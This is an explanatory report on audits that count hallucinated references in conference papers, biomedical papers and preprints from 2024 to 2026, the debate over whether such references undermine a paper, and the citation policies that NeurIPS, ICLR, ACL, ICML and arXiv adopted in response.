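*HalluCitation Matters* covers all 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in 2024 and 2025, including workshops and side tracks. The papers contain about 742,000 references. The researchers checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences, searching for each title in four databases. They found no match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers.

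They checked these by hand and counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details in the reference, such as the authors and page numbers, were wrong. They stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one hallucinated reference, so the study gives the share of papers with at least one but not the share of all references that are hallucinated.

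They confirmed hallucinated references in 295 papers. Only 20 were from 2024 (0.28 percent of that year's papers) and 275 were from 2025 (2.59 percent). EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings, accounted for 154, more than half of the total. The rates by track show where the increase took place:

| Meeting | Main conference | Findings | Workshops | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, 2024 | 0.25% | 0.22% | 0.33% | 0.28% |
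| NAACL 2025 | 0.84% | 2.11% | 3.04% | 1.81% |
| ACL 2025 | 0.82% | 1.30% | 3.78% | 1.91% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3.32% | 3.20% | 5.26% | 3.70% |

(Findings is a companion publication to the main conference. The last column also includes student, industry and demonstration papers.)

At NAACL and ACL, hallucinated citations were mostly in workshops and companion papers. By EMNLP they had spread to the main conference, where the rate was four times that of ACL a few months earlier. The numbers for individual tracks are small, though, and the main-conference rates for NAACL and ACL come from six and 14 papers, respectively.

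EMNLP is probably the best comparison for NeurIPS, because both conferences received their papers in May 2025. EMNLP's main-conference rate is about three times GPTZero's rate for NeurIPS. It is also a minimum, because the researchers checked references to journals and to conferences in other fields only if the entry mentioned arXiv or a conference in their own field. A rate of several percent at NeurIPS is therefore plausible, even without relying on RefChecker.

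At EMNLP 2025, papers on LLM efficiency, AI agents and languages with little training data had relatively high rates of hallucinated citations. Some of these were new subject areas at the conference, and the researchers suggest that organisers had trouble finding qualified reviewers for them. Another possible reason is that papers in new areas cite more recent work, and the citations LLMs invent are most often to recent work.

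### Computing education

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) collected 113,588 references from 5,225 papers on how people learn computing, published between 2021 and April 2026. They used records from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of the field's work.

The team narrowed these down to 464 suspicious references. In 225 of them, the title matched a real ACM paper but the authors did not. The other 239 appeared to cite a computing education publication, but a search for the title found nothing. After searching for each one by hand, they confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. All 14 papers dated from 2025 or 2026, although the search went back to 2021.

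The clearest comparison over time is for the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest meeting. The team found three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where they appeared in 2.3 percent of the papers. These numbers are small, and four full papers contained 13 of the 17 references from 2026.

This study also probably missed many cases. Nearly 74,000 references did not match any ACM record, and Denny and colleagues followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing education publication. They would have missed a reference to a made-up article in a psychology journal, for example. They also did not count references that merely left out some authors, though GPTZero might have listed these.

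Of the 30 confirmed references, 17 have a real title and at least some invented authors. One gives the correct conference and DOI for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but wrongly credits the paper to three prominent researchers. A check of titles alone, like the one in *GhostCite*, would have passed all 17. The search favoured such cases, because half of the suspicious references were included because of their authors. Even so, Xu and colleagues may have missed more references than GPTZero's list suggests.

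### Biomedicine and preprints

The largest audit to count individual false references covers medicine and biology. A Columbia University team led by Maxim Topaz examined about 2.5 million papers added between January 2023 and February 2026 to PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Library of Medicine. It published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references it could check.

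The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference was much lower than at the AI conferences, but it rose quickly:

| Period | Papers affected | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.04% |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.22% |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 0.36% |

Some coverage gives the rate in early 2026 as 56.9 per 10,000 papers, but this is the number of fabricated references. The number of papers with at least one was lower, about 36 per 10,000, because some papers had several.

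The method partly explains why the rates are so low. The software compared each reference with the record for its identifier, then searched four databases for the references that did not match. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the title matched no publication. It would not count a reference that gave a real paper false authors, and it may have skipped references with no identifier. Only 22 of the 100 entries on GPTZero's list have a complete identifier or web address, so this method might have missed most of them.

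CIDRAP reports that the system had a precision of 91 percent, so about nine in 100 of the references it flagged as fabricated were probably real. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said that independent human reviewers had checked the system's results. He also said that he began the study after an AI chatbot added a false reference to a commentary he was writing. He missed it when he checked the references himself, but a journal editor noticed it.

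As on GPTZero's list, most of the affected papers have only one or two false references (2,564 of the 2,810, or 91 percent). One extreme case is a 2025 surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The rate was 57 percent higher in review articles, which summarise earlier research, than in other papers. This matters in medicine because clinical guidelines rely on reviews. Topaz said that 98.4 percent of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted at the time of the audit.

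The increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available LLMs would have reached publication. But the team also found signs of paper mills. Two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects such as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz said the study did not establish the cause of the increase.

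Zhao and colleagues estimated that papers in PubMed Central and three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) contained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, 36 times as many as the Columbia team found in more than three years. Both audits covered roughly 2.5 million papers. Zhao and colleagues included preprints, which may not have gone through peer review or a publisher's checks. Their total is also an estimate based on the rise in unmatched titles, not a count of confirmed cases. Their method can include references that the Columbia team's filters would remove, but any other change that makes titles harder to match would also raise the estimate.

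The computational linguistics study allows a rough test of this approach. Between EMNLP 2024 and EMNLP 2025, the share of papers with an unmatched reference rose by 3.8 percentage points, from 15.0 to 18.8 percent. This closely tracked the share with a confirmed hallucinated reference, which rose by 3.3 points. The approach worked less well for all three conferences together, where the share with an unmatched reference rose by 3.8 points and the share with a confirmed hallucinated one rose by 2.3.

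### The audits compared

| Audit | Papers and period | What counts | Human check | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Errors typical of an LLM, including altered authors or titles | Staff checked the 100 published entries | 1.1% with at least one listed |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 (the audit also covers ICLR, ICML and USENIX Security) | Work does not exist, or authors are substantially wrong | Automated count, with a web search for unresolved cases | About 5% with at least two |
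| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | No work found with a closely matching title | All 2,530 flagged references | 0.89% in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | 17,842 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | Flagged references in each paper until one was confirmed | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
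| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 on computing education, 2021 to April 2026 | No valid record found, and some details verifiably false | All 464 candidates | 2.3% at the 2026 SIGCSE symposium |
| Columbia team, as reported by CIDRAP | About 2.5 million in biomedicine, January 2023 to February 2026 | Title matches no publication | Reviewers validated the system's results | 0.04% in 2023, 0.36% in early 2026 |

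The figures in the last column can't be used to rank fields, because the teams counted different things. Changes within a study are more reliable, since each team used the same method throughout. All four audits in the table that give separate figures for earlier and later papers found an increase, and Russinovich and colleagues report that rates rose at several conferences after the release of ChatGPT. Because these studies found increases using different tools and definitions in different fields, the upward trend is much better established than the rate in any one year.

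The size of the increase is less certain. The rate rose about ninefold in a year in computational linguistics but did not quite double in *GhostCite*. One likely reason is that *GhostCite* also counted wrong titles and untraceable works of the kind that appeared before LLMs, which raises the starting level and makes the growth look smaller. If the average for 2020 to 2024 had continued, it would account for more than half of the papers *GhostCite* counted in 2025, which is a reason not to attribute every false reference at NeurIPS to an LLM.

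Slow indexing could have the opposite effect. Recent papers cite newer work, which databases may not yet include, so automated checks will tend to find more unmatched references in the latest year. This matters less for the computational linguistics, computing education and *GhostCite* figures, because people searched the wider web for each flagged work. It could matter more for Zhao and colleagues' estimate, and for RefChecker's 2025 rate if its web searches missed new or unpublished papers.

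## Does a false reference undermine the paper?

The NeurIPS board said in a statement to Goldman that incorrect references would "not necessarily" invalidate a paper's content, and that determining what GPTZero's findings implied would take "significantly more effort".

There is a good case for this modest claim. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what the introduction cites, and an experiment's results come from its code and data. Suppose a paper opens by saying that language models make mistakes, and cites a study that doesn't exist. The statement is still true, and nothing later in the paper depends on the study. The board also raised the possibility that a garbled reference may refer to a real work the authors have read, and "AutoSciDACT" is a likely example.

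### Hullman's reply

Jessica Hullman, who posts on the Columbia blog, accepted that the proofs and experiments in these papers might be fine, but she still thought the board was wrong. She regards a reference as evidence, because authors cite earlier work partly to support their claims. She argued that a conference should treat invented references as seriously as invented experimental results. In her view, it makes no difference how many false references there are, whether they were accidental, or how likely the main conclusions are to be correct.

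She also argued that authors who use an LLM for their references and leave no time to check them either don't understand the errors LLMs make or don't prioritize getting the facts right. Machine learning researchers usually understand the errors, so she thought the second explanation fitted most cases. She thought the board was signalling that it would tolerate some invented evidence when it said the papers' content might still be valid, and that this would tempt authors to keep taking chances.

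Hullman did not think it mattered much whether the authors corrected or retracted the 2025 papers, and she expected NeurIPS to be lenient because policies on LLMs were changing so quickly. She cared more that the board make clear it would not tolerate hallucinated references in future, and thought it had missed the opportunity.

Her definition of a hallucinated reference is narrower than GPTZero's. She counts a reference as hallucinated only if an average reader could not work out, in a reasonable time, which paper it refers to. That would exclude most of the 12 listed entries that give the title of a real paper, since a reader can search for the title. It would include the false "Mineclip" reference in "AutoSciDACT", even though its authors had a real paper in mind.

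The comparison with invented results is the most doubtful part of her argument. There is usually no other evidence for an invented experimental result, but dozens of real papers may support a well-known claim that has an invented reference. The comparison works better for an unfamiliar claim, because the reference may be the reader's only reason to believe it.

Her standard covers more than hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues think that authors more often cite a real paper for a claim it does not make, and that this is harder to detect. If references are evidence, this is as serious as citing a paper that does not exist, and a program that only checks whether the paper exists will not find it.

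In the comments on Hullman's post, a reader called Raghu argued that citing a nonexistent work is an admission that none of the authors had even glanced at it. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who runs the blog, replied that editing might have introduced the error. One of his own most influential papers had a major error in its second sentence, which he believed a copy editor had introduced by changing the text directly. He and his coauthor had not read the edited version carefully. Gelman thought the NeurIPS cases seemed worse because a computer program had made the changes. He advised authors to ask a program for a list of suggestions and enter them one at a time.

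Raghu agreed that this could happen but thought it was extremely rare, and suspected that most of the authors had simply asked an LLM to write text with references. Neither had figures. But Gelman's example shows that a false reference in the published paper is weak evidence about what the authors had read.

But Gelman was not defending the board. In another comment, he asked why authors include references at all if they don't matter. He wrote that researchers who shrug off such errors are not serious about their research, even if they are serious about its conclusions.

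The board was talking about whether the results are correct, and Hullman was talking about what a conference should accept, so they can both be right about the same paper.

### What the reference supports

Another commenter suggested judging a hallucinated reference by the kind of statement it supports. Many researchers treat some citations as a formality, the commenter wrote, such as the study that a health paper cites to show that a disease is bad. The consequences of a false reference do vary a good deal with its role:

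| Role of the reference | If the reference is false |
|---|---|
| Supports background that specialists already accept | The statement probably still holds, and other sources support it |
| Supplies a step in a proof, or an earlier result for comparison | Readers cannot check that step or comparison until someone finds a real source |
| Cites a real paper under the wrong authors | Readers can find the paper by its title, but its authors lose credit |

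"SHAP Meets Tensor Networks" is a good example of false background references. SHAP is a method for explaining how much each input contributed to a model's output, and the paper is about how hard it is to compute for tensor networks, which represent a huge table of numbers as a set of smaller linked tables. GPTZero listed two of the paper's references. One has the same authors as a real article but a different title, journal and year. GPTZero found no match for the other's title or authors.

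In place of the two false entries, an arXiv version of the paper cites two real articles with the same subjects and first authors, so both entries look like garbled references to real work. The real articles are cited together after a sentence saying that general tensor networks can be hard to handle computationally. The false entries were almost certainly attached to the same sentence, which is there to introduce a simpler kind of network.

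The paper's own hardness result does not depend on that sentence. The paper proves that computing SHAP for general tensor networks is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a problem that computer scientists believe cannot be solved efficiently. The false references do not affect this proof, and that supports the board's position.

The false titles could still mislead a reader. They describe results about "NP-hardness" and "complexity", while the real titles are about finding a good order for combining the tables. Someone who read only the bibliography would think that two articles had been written specifically to establish the claim they are cited for.

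The same proof also depends on a more important reference. The proof combines a method for turning any logical formula into a tensor network with an earlier result that the counting problem can be converted into a SHAP problem. The authors cite another paper for the earlier result, and that paper is not on GPTZero's list. If that reference were false, a reader checking the proof would be stuck at this step. The theorem might still be true, but the authors would have to find a real source or prove the step themselves.

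References that supply a comparison fall in between. The listed reference in "Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification" is real, but it shows how much can depend on one reference. The paper proves a limit on a trained network's errors on new data. Apart from other factors, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Some earlier limits shrank only as 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.01.

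The cited work had already reached 1/n for shallow networks of the same type, and the paper's contribution is to reach it for deep ones. If the cited work did not exist, the new proof would be unaffected, because the paper contains it in full. But one row of the table comparing the paper with earlier results would be fictional, so readers would have a false picture of what was new, and reviewers who relied on the table could misjudge the paper's originality.

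"TokenSwap", a paper about stopping language models from reciting memorised text, has a reference of the third kind. According to Shmatko and colleagues, it cites a real 2023 paper with the right title, conference and year, but only one surname in the author list is correct. A reader can still find the source and check the claims that rely on it, but the authors whose names are missing don't get credit for their work.

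Nobody appears to have sorted the whole list this way. Shmatko and colleagues did not record where each paper cites its false reference, and neither did Ansari, who worked from their table, so it is unknown how many of the entries support something important. At 15 minutes per entry, one person could find the sentences that cite the false references in about 25 hours, though judging what depends on each sentence would often require a specialist.

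### Harm to readers and other researchers

A false reference can do harm even if the paper's results are correct. Ansari argues that these references are not harmless errors, because a nonexistent source supports no claim, cannot be traced, and may credit people with work they did not do. A misspelled name causes none of these problems. Ansari also calls hallucinated references fraudulent even if nobody intended fraud. That is too strong, since fraud normally means deliberate deception, and Ansari acknowledges being unable to determine the authors' intent.

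The most obvious harm is wasted time. Xu and colleagues warn that researchers may try to follow up works that do not exist, and that a false reference in a literature review can mislead people starting new projects. Both are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often readers look for these works or how long they spend looking. *HalluCitation Matters* also raises concerns about damage to a conference's reputation, which nobody seems to have measured either.

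To study who gets credit from hallucinated citations, Zhao and colleagues compared the authors named in those on arXiv with the authors named in real citations from the same field and month. The names in hallucinated citations were 22 percent less likely to match any known researcher. Those that did match belonged to people with 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be male names, a result that Zhao and colleagues describe as suggestive.

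An invented name, especially a common one, can match a real researcher by chance. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by accepting a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's work. Their method looks for titles that do not exist, so it was not designed to measure the credit authors lose when someone cites their real paper under other names, as in "TokenSwap".

The effect on careers is less clear. Universities and funders often use citation counts to judge researchers, and Xu and colleagues worry that false references will distort these measures. The direct effect on citation counts is probably small. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39 percent of references on arXiv were hallucinated in August 2025, and many of those would not add to a real person's count because the authors they list don't exist.

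Real references that LLMs recommend could have a larger effect, because there are far more of them. Zhao and colleagues found that the valid references in affected papers also went more often to productive and highly cited authors than the references in similar papers did. But affected papers tended to come from people who had published less, and newcomers may cite famous work because they know it. The comparison matched papers by date, field and length of bibliography, which would not remove the difference in experience.

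False references also spread. Zhao and colleagues found titles that match no real publication but that Google Scholar records as references in other papers. The rate of such titles has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Some were probably copied from other papers, though two authors could also get the same false title from an LLM. Copying makes false references harder to detect, because Zhao and colleagues' software accepts a title as valid if there is consistent evidence that several papers cite it.

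Journals remove few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Some of these may be real works that were hard to find, which an editor would have had no reason to remove.

Several of these researchers also warn that future LLMs will learn false references from published papers and repeat them, though there is little evidence of this so far.

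### Do false references predict other errors?

Hullman's argument about carelessness suggests that papers with false references should have more errors elsewhere, if their authors are careless in general.

The best evidence for this comes from arXiv, where moderators screen papers before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, hallucinated references made up 2.2 percent of all references in these manuscripts, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they were probably reacting mostly to other problems. But rejection by arXiv does not mean that a paper's results are wrong, and an estimated 78.8 percent of hallucinated references got past the moderators.

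Hallucinated references were also more common in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of LLMs, and in papers by small teams. In many fields, the last author listed is the senior researcher. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers. Inexperienced authors could make other mistakes too, or they could just be less likely to recognise a false reference.

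Other results from the same study are a reason for caution about condemning a whole paper. Most of the increase came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched. On arXiv, the share of such papers rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half of references unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In biomedicine, the highest-impact journals had markedly fewer hallucinated references and the lowest-impact journals had markedly more, with no clear trend in between.

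The low ratings of the affected ICLR papers are weaker evidence, because GPTZero reported no ratings for the other papers. The papers on the NeurIPS list are a special group because reviewers had already judged them good enough to accept.

None of these studies tested whether the papers' findings were correct. The Decoder asked whether the NeurIPS papers also contain invented facts, which GPTZero had not investigated. Researchers could test this by checking the proofs and rerunning the experiments in affected and unaffected papers on similar subjects, without knowing which papers had false references. Until someone does this, a false reference is a good reason to examine a paper more closely, but not enough to conclude that its results are wrong.

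### Would fewer references help?

Gelman asked why authors include references that don't matter, and a more radical response is to leave them out. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, a blog post from August 2026, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis first describes a technical fix, then argues that it would not address the real problem.

Under this fix, authors would embed in their paper the official record for every cited work with a DOI, taken from the agency that registered it. Conference software could compare the embedded record with the agency's copy, then check that the printed reference resembled it. These checks would catch a made-up DOI immediately, as well as a real DOI attached to the wrong title. A person would check references without a DOI.

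It would help less with references that have no DOI, such as most of the entries on GPTZero's list. Spinellis also points out that a correct record shows only that a work exists, not that it supports the claim.

Spinellis suspects that many citations are perfunctory and there mainly for show. As support, he quotes a colleague who described hallucinated references as "very much typos" that do not change a paper's conclusions. A long bibliography used to be evidence that the authors had read widely, because it took work to compile. Now an LLM can produce one in seconds, so it is no longer good evidence of that.

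He therefore proposes that conferences stop expecting long bibliographies and detailed related-work sections, and stop allowing extra pages for references. Authors would cite only the papers needed to support their claims. They would also publish a record of an AI-assisted literature search, including the queries, the papers it found and the analysis. Reviewers would concentrate on whether the work was significant.

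Spinellis cites as precedent Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, which has no references, and his paper on general relativity, which has three. These papers show that excellent research is possible without a bibliography, but not that reviewers could judge the originality of thousands of similar papers without one, especially when the contribution is an improvement on earlier results, as in "Optimal Rates". Spinellis would keep references to such results, but authors and reviewers would often disagree about which references a claim needs.

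The proposal would probably remove many background references like the two in "SHAP Meets Tensor Networks", where a false entry damages the argument least. It would not make the remaining references, which matter most, any more accurate. But a shorter list would be easier to check by hand. At two minutes per reference, a reviewer could check 15 in half an hour.

The recorded search could have problems too. Reviewers who have no time to check a bibliography may not read a search log either, and an AI system can overlook or misdescribe relevant papers. If AI tools favour prominent authors, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest, relying on them to find related work could make lesser-known researchers even harder to find. The same objection applies to Spinellis's suggestion that award committees might ask AI systems for a shortlist of influential papers instead of counting citations.

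## What have NeurIPS and other venues done since?

When researchers submitted their 2025 papers, NeurIPS already had a rule against using LLM-generated references without verifying their "correctness, existence and appropriateness". Its policy on LLMs gave this as an example of a Code of Conduct violation. In the same policy, NeurIPS reserved the right to investigate a paper at any time, even after the conference, and to revoke its publication if the authors had violated the code.

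GPTZero told readers that hallucinated citations were grounds for rejection or revocation under this policy. That is roughly right about revocation, although NeurIPS only reserved the right to revoke. NeurIPS did not mention rejection in the policy, but a conference that can revoke a published paper can presumably also reject one during review. To apply the policy's example, NeurIPS would have to conclude that an LLM had produced the reference and that nobody had checked it properly. An author who got the wrong AugMix title from OpenReview's citation button would not fit the example, but would still have broken the general requirement that everything in a paper be correct.

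### What happened to the listed papers?

NeurIPS does not appear to have announced a retraction, correction or investigation of any paper on GPTZero's list. In its January 2026 statement to Goldman, the board left open what the findings implied, and no later decision seems to be public.

The known corrections came from authors, who sent GPTZero the intended reference for "AutoSciDACT" and replaced the two false entries in "SHAP Meets Tensor Networks" with real articles in an arXiv version. These corrections may not have changed the files in the NeurIPS proceedings. GPTZero published its list more than six weeks after the conference ended, and the short period for updating papers may have been over by then.

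Nobody appears to have published a count of how many authors have fixed their references, though anyone could make one by comparing the papers now in the proceedings with GPTZero's table.

### The NeurIPS rules for 2026

NeurIPS kept the same basic approach the following year. It lets authors use any tool to prepare a paper and makes them responsible for all of its contents, including the references, according to the main track's handbook. NeurIPS also states there that hallucinated citations violate the Code of Conduct. This rule is firmer than the 2025 example because it applies regardless of how much checking the authors did.

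NeurIPS names no penalty in that passage. Elsewhere in the handbook, it lists possible penalties for violating its separate Code of Ethics, such as revoking a paper's publication or informing the authors' institutions. For plagiarism, the penalty includes rejecting all the papers under consideration.

NeurIPS gave authors in its Evaluations and Datasets track similar instructions to verify their citations. Submissions to that track with new datasets also had to include a file describing the data in a standard format. The organisers rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid file, and reviewers got an automated report on each remaining file. NeurIPS does not appear to have announced a similar automated check of references in any track, or to have published how many 2026 submissions it rejected because of their references.

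NeurIPS announced many rejections over AI-written text in its position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view. The track required authors to write the final text largely themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Its chairs ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 969 submissions. They desk-rejected 178 (18.4 percent), which means they rejected them for breaking a rule, without a verdict from reviewers on the work. They asked for proof that another 123 had complied.

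The chairs based these decisions on the detector's scores, the authors' statements about AI use, and other submissions by the same authors. The published criteria did not involve references. When the chairs tested the detector, they classed using an LLM to clean up citation formatting as clearly permissible, though this is one of the documented ways an LLM can introduce errors into a correct bibliography.

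### ACL rejected more than 100 accepted papers

ACL went much further than NeurIPS, rejecting more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work. It found them while checking the camera-ready versions for its 2026 meeting. ACL (2026) had accepted 2,296 papers for the main conference and 2,163 for Findings, so it rejected about 2 percent of them.

An automated system first flagged suspicious citations. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, and the senior area chairs then reviewed every flagged citation to confirm that the cited work did not exist. The program chairs said they could use the system at this point because the papers were about to be published and no longer had to be anonymous. They did not name the system or report how many of its flags were wrong.

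The rate of about 2 percent is higher than *HalluCitation Matters* found for the main conference and Findings at ACL 2025, even though ACL had already rejected submissions in which reviewers noticed non-existent references. But the study checked only some kinds of references, so its method may explain part of the difference.

The program chairs argued that a citation is a formal claim that two works are related, and that inventing a citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. They also warned that false references spread and create a record of works that never existed. Their argument is close to Hullman's view that references are evidence. The chairs did not claim that the rejected papers had wrong results.

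The chairs applied the rule whether a person or an LLM had produced the reference. That makes it easier to enforce, because the chairs did not have to work out where a reference came from. They only had to establish that the work did not exist, which is already hard. It also means that an author who copied a false reference from another paper in good faith could lose an accepted paper. The chairs considered this fair because they expect authors to confirm by hand that every source exists and is relevant.

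The chairs said they regretted the work that authors and reviewers had lost, and acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. Their statement does not mention an appeal or a chance to correct the reference. After a meeting with the ACL executive, they added that affected papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process. Even an author who needed to delete only one line would therefore presumably have to wait for another round of review.

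### ICLR checked papers during review

ICLR looked for false references before deciding which papers to accept. Its policy for the 2026 conference required authors to disclose any use of an LLM and made them responsible for the output. A substantial falsehood from an LLM would violate the Code of Ethics, and the organisers could desk-reject the paper.

In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR confirmed that some submissions contained hallucinated references and said it was already desk-rejecting them. It was then relying on area chairs to find the references, and planned to use AI-text detectors to choose which papers they examined. Choosing papers this way could easily miss some of the worst cases, such as the four papers with the most entries on GPTZero's NeurIPS list, which have no AI-text label.

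ICLR later used software to check references. As ICLR described it in March 2026, the software extracted each reference and searched for it in several databases and on the web, but had "a significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to real papers when authors had translated the non-English titles into English. Area chairs reviewed the flags, and program chairs then checked all of them again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

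GPTZero may have supplied the system. Tian said that ICLR had hired the company, but the organisers did not name a supplier. GPTZero wrote in its December 2025 report that a single clear hallucination could be enough for rejection under ICLR's policy, and the organisers applied the policy that way.

In total, ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 valid submissions (4 percent), but it did not report how many of these were rejected for false references. Li and colleagues collected 807 false references from rejected ICLR papers, which suggests that many were. The number of papers can't be determined from that count because some may have had several false references.

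#### The 2027 rules

ICLR requires every paper for its next conference to include a section on how the authors used AI. Under its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, authors must disclose, for example, that an LLM helped with a proof or interpreted results. ICLR only recommends disclosure when an LLM identified relevant literature or formatted references, although both tasks can produce false references. The policy has no separate rule on hallucinated references, but a substantial falsehood from an LLM "might lead to desk rejection".

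Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, the organisers may also reject all of the papers submitted by a reviewer who writes a review containing hallucinations.

ICLR also limited the number of submissions. In the author guidelines, ICLR allows at most 20 papers per author, and only one if neither the author nor any coauthor has published at a major machine learning venue. The organisers' main aim was to reduce the load on reviewers. In a post explaining the limits, ICLR reported that about 20 percent of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, and that it had desk-rejected a quarter of those. (A quarter of 20 percent of 19,525 is about 980, which is more than the 779 desk rejections it reported earlier, so the two posts must count differently.)

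Fewer submissions from newcomers might also mean fewer false references, because the arXiv papers that contained them tended to come from less experienced authors. But the organisers noted that newcomers had submitted many excellent papers, and a limit on submission numbers does not separate those from the rest.

The 2027 guidelines could make it easier to trace false references that authors add in response to reviewers. Authors could revise their papers until 11 November 2026, and the organisers planned to compare each revised file with the original, which would show any added references. However, authors could still add false references after that comparison, because they will upload their camera-ready versions in February 2027.

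ICLR is due to announce its decisions on 9 December 2026. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, an October blog post by Nihar Shah (2026), gives some evidence that authors were still submitting text they had not read carefully. It lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions and ten arXiv papers with signs of unfinished work, such as "TBD" or a note that the results in a table are placeholders. According to one note, all the values are simulated and should be replaced by actual results. Shah found the papers with an automated search and checked them by hand. He cautions that the notes do not establish whether the authors used AI or meant to mislead anyone. These findings do not directly concern references, but authors who overlook a warning about their own results could easily overlook a false reference.

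### ICML and arXiv

ICML, the third of the large general machine learning conferences, has no specific rule on hallucinated references in its 2026 *Peer-review Ethics* rules. The rules prohibit knowingly inaccurate statements, but an author who never checked a reference may not know that it is false. An author who finds a significant error before publication must tell the organisers, then correct the paper if possible or retract it.

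The penalty could still be severe. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that if the organisers decide a paper is low-quality AI-generated content, they may reject every submission by any of its authors, including coauthors who did not know about the problem. The organisers also planned to offer authors an LLM that would comment on drafts before the deadline, but did not say whether it would check references.

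ICML desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2 percent of submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken rules on LLM use when reviewing other papers. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reviewers had broken these rules after agreeing to follow them. ICML does not appear to have published a number for hallucinated references.

In May 2026, 404 Media reported that Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, had announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. His examples included hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments. He argued that if authors have not checked the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". According to The Next Web, one offence is enough for a ban, but a section chair must confirm the evidence and authors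 can appeal.

ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave more details to CERN Courier (2026). An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about those it misses. After the year, authors can ask arXiv to reinstate them, but some must first submit papers, typically three, that have passed peer review elsewhere. ArXiv usually holds all coauthors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration with thousands of members, it would leave the main penalty to the collaboration. The magazine describes the ban as enforcement of existing policy, not a new rule.

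ArXiv does not appear to have published how many authors it has suspended. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on such a large scale. Zhao and colleagues' estimate that most hallucinated references were getting past arXiv's moderators supports that doubt, although it predates the ban. By October, submissions had doubled in two years, and Gault (2026) reported that arXiv was limiting how many papers people could submit because moderators could not keep up.

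### When should a conference check?

The venues have made different choices about when to look for false references and what to do about them:

| Venue | When it checks references | Who confirms a problem | Consequence | Papers or authors penalised for false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | No systematic check announced | Not stated | Possible loss of publication | None announced |
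| NeurIPS 2026 | No systematic check announced | Not stated | Violation of the Code of Conduct | None announced |
| ICLR 2026 | During review | At least three people, including area chairs and program chairs | Desk rejection, with an appeal | Not reported separately from the 779 desk rejections |
| ACL 2026 | During review, and again at the camera-ready stage | Program chairs and senior area chairs, at the camera-ready stage | Rejection, then normal resubmission | More than 100 accepted papers, plus earlier submissions |
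| ICML 2026 | No systematic check announced | Not stated | No specific penalty | None announced |
| arXiv | On submission, and after complaints | A section chair | One-year suspension, with an appeal | Not published |

RefChecker costs about four cents per paper to run. The table below estimates the total cost for NeurIPS 2025 and the human work that would follow. It assumes 50 references per paper, a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, and five minutes for a person to check each false alarm.

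| What NeurIPS would check | Papers | Cost of the software | False alarms | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 21,575 | $863 | 5,390 | 450 hours |
| Accepted papers only | 5,290 | $212 | 1,320 | 110 hours |

Even if every submission were checked, the work would be manageable if the 1,663 area chairs shared it. Each would spend about 16 minutes checking about three false alarms. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, each would spend about 2.7 hours. If three people had to look at every flag, as at ICLR, the totals would triple. The software's accuracy therefore matters far more to the organisers than its price.

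An early check can save reviewers time. If NeurIPS had turned away 5 percent of its 2025 submissions before review, reviewers would have had at least 3,200 fewer reviews to write. ICLR probably saved reviewers less time than it could have, because they had already posted reviews when it described its plans in November.

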